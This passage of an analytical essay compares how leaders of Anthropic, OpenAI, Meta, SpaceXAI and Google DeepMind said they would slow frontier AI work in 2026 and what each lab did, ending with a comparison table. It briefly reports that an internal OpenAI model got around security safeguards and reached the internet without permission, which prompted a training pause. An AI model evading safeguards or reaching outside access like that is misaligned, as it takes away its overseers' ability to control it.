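The estimates in the lower rows are medians from the AI Futures Project and are highly uncertain. They assume that each wait continues throughout the period and that the longer one starts in January 2027. On these figures, Amodei was willing to do alone roughly a fifth of what he asked companies to do together. This is consistent with him meaning what he says about rivals, since he would presumably do the same amount in both cases if they didn't matter to him, and nothing alone if he only wanted the credit. It also shows that there were options between racing and stopping.

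Self-interest can explain part of Anthropic's support for slowing down. Its share offering that month had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford to wait. It had also just been publicly accused of racing to build dangerous AI. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, thought Anthropic was using the panic to win a protected position under a federal charter. Two of Amodei's requests count somewhat against that theory. He wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for following the rules.

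Mowshowitz accepts much of the essay, including its argument that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He still objects to the race to the top.

### OpenAI's answer the same day

Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

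OpenAI wanted shared rules so that careful laboratories would not be left behind, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI's complaint about the disadvantage of acting alone has some weight because the company had already taken on that disadvantage by pausing.

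OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, to define a limit. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Rivals could compare scores on the same text without showing each other how they built their models. But perplexity may miss important gains in ability, because reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August, can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

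Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it, so a rival who wanted to accept could not have known what he was agreeing to. They also wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. That view is close to Zuckerberg's and is in tension with their request that competitors hold back together.

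### Whether each company's condition was met

| Company | What its leaders had said would make it slow down | Had that happened by early December 2026? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Others at or near the frontier slow down too, and somebody can verify it | No | Paused some training, admitted evaluators, delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, began a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Nothing, for its own safety delays; shared standards, for pacing the whole field | No shared standard on pace existed | Paused some training in August and again in September, agreed to admit evaluators |
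| Meta | Nothing; Zuckerberg rejected coordination | Does not apply | Delayed its Muse model for several months, by Zuckerberg's account |
| SpaceXAI | A pause that looked realistic, in Musk's words of 2023 | Only in part | No slowdown has come to light |
| Google DeepMind | All the other big companies are willing to pause | No | No slowdown has come to light |

Anthropic did more than its June statement required, since its rivals had not slowed down together and outsiders could not yet verify what they were doing. This is good evidence that its leaders want a slower pace, but it weakens their February claim that acting alone makes little sense. The company would say, fairly, that six weeks is different from the months or years its old policy might have forced it to pause. But then the argument about rivals shows only that there is a limit to how long a company can wait.

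OpenAI's conduct supports the same reading, though both of its pauses followed something going wrong. It has not yet shown what it would do if a rival slowed down while OpenAI's own models were behaving well. Anthropic's delay gave it that opportunity, but on 30 November OpenAI proposed rules that would bind everyone and did not match the delay.

Zuckerberg had never promised to slow down if his rivals did. Musk's position is harder to assess. When he launched xAI, he called a pause unrealistic. By the autumn of 2026 a pause was more realistic than at any time since then, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for a slower pace. That summer Musk had told *The Economist* that the heads of the laboratories should meet, and that competitors should have a week or two to examine each other's new models because they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". Rivals would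 also have an incentive to exaggerate faults and learn each other's secrets, but he could have tested the idea by letting them examine his own next model.

Hassabis had set the most demanding condition of all, and Meta's refusal meant that he never had to show whether he meant it.
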